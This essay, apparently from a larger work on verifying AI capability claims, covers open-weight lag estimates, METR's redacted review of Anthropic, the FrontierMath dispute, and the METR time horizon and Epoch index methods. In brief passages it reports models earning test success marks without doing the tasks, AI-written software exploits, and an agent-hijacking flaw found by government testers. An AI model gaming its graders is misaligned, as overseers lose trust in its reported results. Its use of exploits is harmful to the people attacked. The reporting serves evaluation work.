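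Downloading the weights is more like receiving another laboratory's sample. When cold fusion groups sent their cells elsewhere, the effect usually failed to appear, whereas a downloaded model keeps its abilities. Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that released weights let other organisations host and modify a model. The developer can't update or withdraw that copy, or see the test questions. Not everyone can run the largest models, though. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each.

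If test answers leaked into a model's training data, every downloaded copy will get the same inflated score, just as a contaminated sample shared between labs carries its impurities to each one. Models trained by different companies are a better but imperfect check, because the companies collect much of the same text from the web.

Outsiders who want to run a comparable model themselves have to wait for an open-weight one. To measure that wait, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. By that method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release. The research group Epoch AI collects its own similar estimates in *Open-weight models*. In one of them, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry found that the best open-weight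 model for computer security was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |
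| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days (177 for the best American one) |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the 93-day lag and Amazon's Ergo the 177-day lag. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

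General scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months when the questions were public and 8 to 10 months when they were private. Part of any lag in computer security may be deliberate. According to Maier, Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing the weights.

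All of these estimates are under a year. An ability that one AI company demonstrates privately has usually appeared in a downloadable model within months, whereas cold fusion's supporters still have no cell that outsiders can run. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Because the model's weights are public, any laboratory with the hardware can repeat that test without Z.ai's permission.

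### The refutability gap

Elchanan Mossel, a mathematician at MIT, argues that this kind of checking isn't possible for reports that language models have reasoned their way to new science. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026), revised in June as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, applies the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientific statement must be open to refutation, and identifies several obstacles to refuting these reports.

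Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they can't be sure that a supposed discovery wasn't already in it, perhaps in another language or in different terms. Most major models change continuously, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Reports seldom include the full transcript, so readers can't tell how much the scientist contributed through the prompts. Reports also tend to omit failed attempts and what the same researchers could have done without AI.

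Mossel therefore wants developers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the finished model and every prompt. This is demanding but possible. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models, with a tool that matches the models' output to the training text. OLMo models are well behind the leading ones, so studying them can't establish what the leading ones do.

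The argument is strong against claims that a model reasoned its way to a result rather than recalling it, and against claims about how much of a discovery was the machine's own work. A press release can use the same words whether a mathematician supplied the key idea in the fourth prompt or pasted in the problem and gave no further help.

Outsiders can refute a company's claim even if the company hasn't fully disclosed its methods. Anyone with a clear sky can see that an almanac has mispredicted an eclipse, without knowing how the publisher calculated it. Likewise, if a company claims that its model solves 60% of a certain kind of new problem, the claim will fail if somebody writes 200 such problems and the model solves only 40.

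Outsiders can sometimes refute claims of novelty too. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, pointed out that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom didn't need the training data to show this. Confirming novelty is harder, because failing to find an earlier solution doesn't prove that none exists. There is less doubt when the problem is famous, since specialists would probably have heard of a published solution.

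Whether a result is correct doesn't depend on who thought of it. A proof that a computer has checked line by line is valid even if the model copied it, and a working program runs no matter whose idea it was. So Mossel's gap doesn't undermine most capability claims. It is a bigger problem for claims that AI speeds up research, because those depend on comparing the results with what people would have done without it.

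### Findings from inside the company

Some of the most important claims about AI concern what happens inside the companies' own laboratories. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored well above the earlier trend, the company said that human research had produced the gains, not help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation that its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved. The details were sensitive, so the company also called this evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders could measure the jump themselves but had to take the company's word for the cause.

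One remedy is to give outsiders access to information that a company doesn't publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its stated reason was that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

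According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

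Only part of the evidence that AI models are improving faster is public. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could have attributed the faster rise to a single jump at Mythos. Ruling that out required scores from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

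METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic used that right to remove more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so readers shouldn't assume that the hidden case is stronger than the public one.

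METR's review of Anthropic is testimony rather than replication. It is better testimony than Andrea Rossi's cold fusion reactor received, because METR disclosed what was missing and, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic supplied the data and could decline individual requests. In an earlier review of the company, METR had conceded that its own practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

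Access revealed information that outsiders would have missed. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

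### Who pays the testers, and who can shut them out

METR is funded by donors and took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is dependent in other ways. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit, and adds that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

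The last point is the most serious, because an evaluator that wants to return has a reason to be polite. There is some evidence that METR is not too polite. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. The ties might also bias METR towards believing in rapid progress, as many people in AI companies do, but Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

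Redaction on the scale of November's is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The best-known dispute about funding concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that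 its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder to be allowed to.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. In January 2025 Epoch published the agreement's terms and said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When OpenAI released o3 to customers that April, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December score was far too large to be chance, but OpenAI may have used more computing power in its test, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested, so customers could not buy the system that got the headline score.

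Epoch has since begun to evaluate other people's benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that one of eight benchmarks passed, three were flawed, and four lacked enough information for a verdict. Epoch has also added a set of research problems that nobody had solved when it chose them, so there was no answer key for a sponsor to see.

Government testers don't need the companies' money. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's technology ministry, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. In November 2024 the two bodies, then both called AI safety institutes, jointly published tests of a Claude model that Anthropic had given them access to before release. Government testers can also get deeper access than the public. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models without the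 usual safeguards. The same year, CAISI worked with OpenAI and found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Both bodies relied on the companies' cooperation for this work, and governments have interests of their own. CAISI's parent department promotes American industry. When CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, the commerce secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. That is a reason to check the comparison. Outsiders can check DeepSeek's side of it, because CAISI downloaded the models' weights and ran them on its own machines. Government and private testers are also not entirely separate. METR lists the British institute as a partner and belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency,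 so agreement among the three is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among three independent testers would be.

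## What have independent testers measured?

The most quoted outside measurement is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best models, using a new set of tasks. Critics have disputed almost every step in deriving these two figures from the raw results, and METR has conceded a good deal of the criticism. The finding that horizons have grown has held up much better than the figures themselves.

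### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script among four files, take a person a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.

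METR first timed professionals, with about five years' experience on average, doing the tasks. They generally had the same instructions as the AI agents and no prior knowledge of the code. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR had no usable time, its staff or an outside expert estimated one.

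Each model then works as an agent on the same tasks, typically attempting each one six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Some models find ways to get a success mark without doing the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software flags suspicious attempts and several people review them before the results count.

Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline:

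P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. (Equivalently, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of t rises.) When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. For any other success rate p, the horizon is:

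h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.8, which is invented for this example. At 80% success, 1/p − 1 equals 0.25, and 0.25 to the power of 1/0.8 is about 0.18. The 80% horizon is therefore 16 × 0.18, or just under 3 hours. The model would have about a one-in-four chance of completing a 64-hour task. With a slope of 1.6 instead, the 80% horizon would be 6.7 hours.

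A gap of this size is normal. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A buyer of dependable software might want a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. One of the paper's main authors estimated in a January note from METR (2026) that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of errors.

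The name "time horizon" misleads people because it refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model works alone. A model with a 16-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, some of which it does much more reliably than others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

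### From one hour to 27

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through the models in between and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). They noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

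In January 2026 METR revised the test, increasing the number of tasks to 228 and the number rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how this changed some of the horizons, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
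| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Older models mostly fell and newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

The revised test soon became too easy. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. That left too few unsolved tasks to show how much better the next model was. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were "unreliable" with those tasks.

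METR therefore needed longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update also included more open-ended work, at which models were weaker.

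An increase from one hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or roughly one every 4.2 months. The original trend of one doubling every seven months would have reached only about seven hours. But the tasks changed during that period, so some of the difference could come from changes in the test.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace has been to judge, even for someone close to the field. In January, Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is far closer to the January forecast, but both forecasts were about tasks like the old ones, and the new tasks may be harder than old tasks of the same length.

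### Are the tasks realistic?

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can mark them. Most paid work has none of these features. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking people to fix real problems in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. So a task that METR rates at two hours might take someone who knows the project between 7 and 24 minutes. METR now tells readers to picture a new employee or a freelancer when they interpret its task times.

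Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent is working. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't confined to the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about work far messier than anything in the test.

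Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR also found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, and regards this as support for the general trend.

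A critic quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, rejects that support, arguing that many of the other benchmarks rely on guesses about how long tasks take humans, that their tasks are just as artificial, and that the leading companies train their models hard for all of them. This is a good reason not to treat the other fields as independent confirmation. But training on thousands of programming tasks does make a model better at them, so the trend could be real for that kind of work and exaggerate progress elsewhere.

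One result casts doubt on whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real fees. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success, although the price should reflect the hours the job takes. The METR author who described this result in January still didn't know why.

### Does it matter that the human times are rough?

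METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Times from real attempts are noisy too. METR (2026) calculated in a March technical note that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

This noise tends to inflate the longest horizons because the tasks rated longest are often ones whose length somebody overestimated. METR's rough correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, reduced those horizons by 10–15%.

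METR's choice to leave out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length has the opposite effect, making the tasks, and so the horizons, look shorter than they should. If someone gives up after six hours, the task may well take more than six hours. In the original study, people failed at 272 of their 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026) treated each human task time as uncertain and calculated how that uncertainty affected the final results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

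If every human time were 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the published data can't test. If so, the long tasks are longer than their ratings, and the horizon has grown faster than METR reports. Overestimating the length of long tasks that nobody timed would have the opposite effect, and a colleague of the METR author had already warned that such overestimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

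The reanalysis is reassuring about the human times, but it used METR's own tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its January revision alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems other researchers took from well-known open-source projects. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but the doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days for models of the same period on METR's tasks.

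A few tasks can also greatly change a single model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the revised suite is public. Without the public tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons for most other models change by 5–10%. Almost all of the drop comes from a few public problems about speeding up or improving machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and Opus 4.6 was particularly good at this kind of work, so METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

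### Does the curve fit?

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. The logistic curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which moves its 50% mark to longer tasks. METR tested this by altering the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

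These results cast doubt on any single horizon figure. They cast less doubt on the trend, because a commenter on *how to game the metr plot* points out that many different curves through the same data still show exponential growth.

A deeper problem is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. If the time a task takes humans is a good stand-in for its difficulty, each doubling of that time should make the task harder for AI by about the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their model estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, and it predicted results it wasn't fitted to more accurately than METR's model did. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumed. Moving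 from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in human time. Their finding means that the growth roughly between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 represents a smaller gain in ability than it seems to. Growth since then has been above 30 minutes, where their objection mostly doesn't apply.

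Predicting where the curve goes next is much harder. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's results from the revised tasks. The models fit the data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. Kwa and colleagues' first extrapolation had AI reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. According to the METR author's January note, changing a single assumption in one well-known forecasting model, about how the doubling time itself changes, can move the predicted date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

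The measure may also stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra notes that nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project that takes one person a year usually consists of many shorter jobs. An agent that can reliably do two-week jobs might then make progress on projects of almost any size, so "a one-year horizon" would not describe any further ability. Cotra suspects this won't quite work, because dividing a big project well is itself a long task.

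### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges the results of many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The calculation gives each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

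The number a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and values of a that together best reproduce all the known scores. No model needs to take every test, as long as enough of the tests have models in common. When one benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can still distinguish between models, so the index stays useful for longer than a single test does.

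In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees' work.

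A point on the index has no meaning outside it. Epoch originally fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The predicted scores would all stay the same if Epoch added 50 to every ability and every difficulty, or if it stretched the upper half of the scale and changed the shape of the curve to match.

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units. On that view, the step from 169 to 174 can't be called larger or smaller than an earlier step from 150 to 155. An hour is a real unit, but it measures the human's work, not the model's ability. If three models have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours, the second step is four times as large as the first when measured in hours (12 against 3), but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. The test results don't show which description is right, and Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows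 that equal steps on the logarithmic scale can also differ in difficulty.

Eighteenth-century thermometers had a similar defect. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in constant proportion to each other, so two thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. Both still showed correctly which of two baths was hotter. Similarly, a capability scale can rank models even if its intervals aren't equal, and people can still use it to predict scores on the tests it covers.

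The argument about units weakens claims about how fast models are improving. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before came from an index of this type. That ratio assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, and no one can check this from the scores alone.

### A test that needs no scale

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that its staff had built. To take over the network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged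 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. But one success proves that the model can do it. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

### How large is the effect compared with the noise?

METR's horizons have large errors, but their growth is much larger than the errors, unlike much of cold fusion's excess heat. On the revised tasks, GPT-4's interval ends at 6.9 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's begins at 170 minutes. Even between those two limits, the horizon grew about 25-fold in less than three years. Some of that growth is in the range where extra minutes add little difficulty, but much of it isn't. When METR improved the test in January, the measured growth got faster.

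The measurements firmly establish that newer models can do much longer software tasks than those of two or three years ago. The measurements are much less reliable for ranking models with similar results. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap for most of their length, though their ranking is somewhat firmer than the overlap suggests. Both models took the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both results.

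The exact length of a horizon is the weakest part of the evidence. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author wrote in January that they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

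## What do wide use and checkable results add to test scores?

More than a billion people use AI. In July 2025, ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users, who sent it about 18 billion messages a week, according to a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard. These people presumably find it useful, which they can judge without a benchmark, but large numbers of people have also kept using products that do nothing.

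Homeopathy has had customers for more than two centuries, although many of its remedies are so dilute that they probably don't contain a single molecule of the original substance. Most colds clear up within ten days whatever the patient takes, so someone who takes a homeopathic pill for a cold gets better and credits the pill. The ADE 651 did more harm. A British company sold it to Iraq's security forces as a bomb detector for thousands of dollars each, but it was a hand grip with a swivelling antenna and no working electronics. An English court jailed the seller, James McCormick, for fraud in 2013, yet Iraqi police were still using the device at checkpoints in 2016.

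A guard could easily come to trust the detector. Suppose one car in 10,000 carries a bomb. A guard who waves every car through is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, with or without a detector. The bomb that gets through goes off somewhere else, and the guard may never learn which checkpoint the car passed.

So wide use is evidence that a product works only if users quickly see whether its output was right. Much everyday use of AI meets this condition. Someone who asks for a program to rename 500 files knows within seconds whether the files have new names. Someone who asks about a rash, or for a summary of a report they will never read, is closer to the guard's position. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and their opponents noticed the problem when they couldn't find the cases.

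### Do users know how much they gain?

A programmer can see whether code runs, but not how long the same job would have taken without AI. In early 2025, METR measured AI's effect on speed by recruiting 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed jobs their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each job whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

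The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read a description of the trial forecast larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. It is more certain that the programmers misjudged AI's effect, because even if AI slowed them by only 2%, they had overestimated its benefit by 22 percentage points. They made this error despite being reasonably good at judging which jobs would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

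Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had far more knowledge of that code than any model had. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well help with small new projects or unfamiliar code, and cautioned against generalising from the result. The models tested are also long out of date.

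METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time when allowed to use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

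The team doesn't trust these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the jobs assigned to be done without AI. Programmers who ran an agent and did something else while they waited also found it hard to say how long a job had taken. METR now thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (METR, 2026).

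The refusals are weak evidence too. The programmers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time, and a devoted user of homeopathy might well turn down a trial that could give them a placebo. The comparison of two hours with 20 is harder to dismiss, because a programmer is much less likely to imagine a tenfold difference than one of 20%.

Self-reported gains have kept growing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported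 at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated.

Other research on AI coding assistants shows a similar gap. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of that research, Wittig (2026) found that the reported effects are often positive, but more so when researchers ask people for their impressions than when they take measurements. Results from studies of the code that programmers ship range from no effect to 40% more accepted changes, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools.

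METR has since tried a design that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, chosen at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. One task is a narrow basis for a general figure, and the design can't show how either group would have done without AI. But the speed-up was measured from the work done and doesn't depend on people's impressions of how fast they were.

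Use is therefore good evidence that AI often produces working code, and poor evidence of how much time it saves.

### A result that anyone can check by hand

Some AI results can be checked without trusting a user's impression, a benchmark or the developer. The simplest recent example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1939. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude Fable 5 and announced it on 19 July 2026.

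The conjecture concerns maps that take each point to another point by means of polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant gives the factor by which such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if that factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that sends different points to the same place can't be undone, so one such map with a constant factor is enough to refute the conjecture. Alpöge's map takes the point (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃), where:

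f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, and the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The mapping sends both points, and also (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point. The determinant must also be constant. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives its value as −2 by direct computation, which is tedious by hand but takes algebra software a moment.

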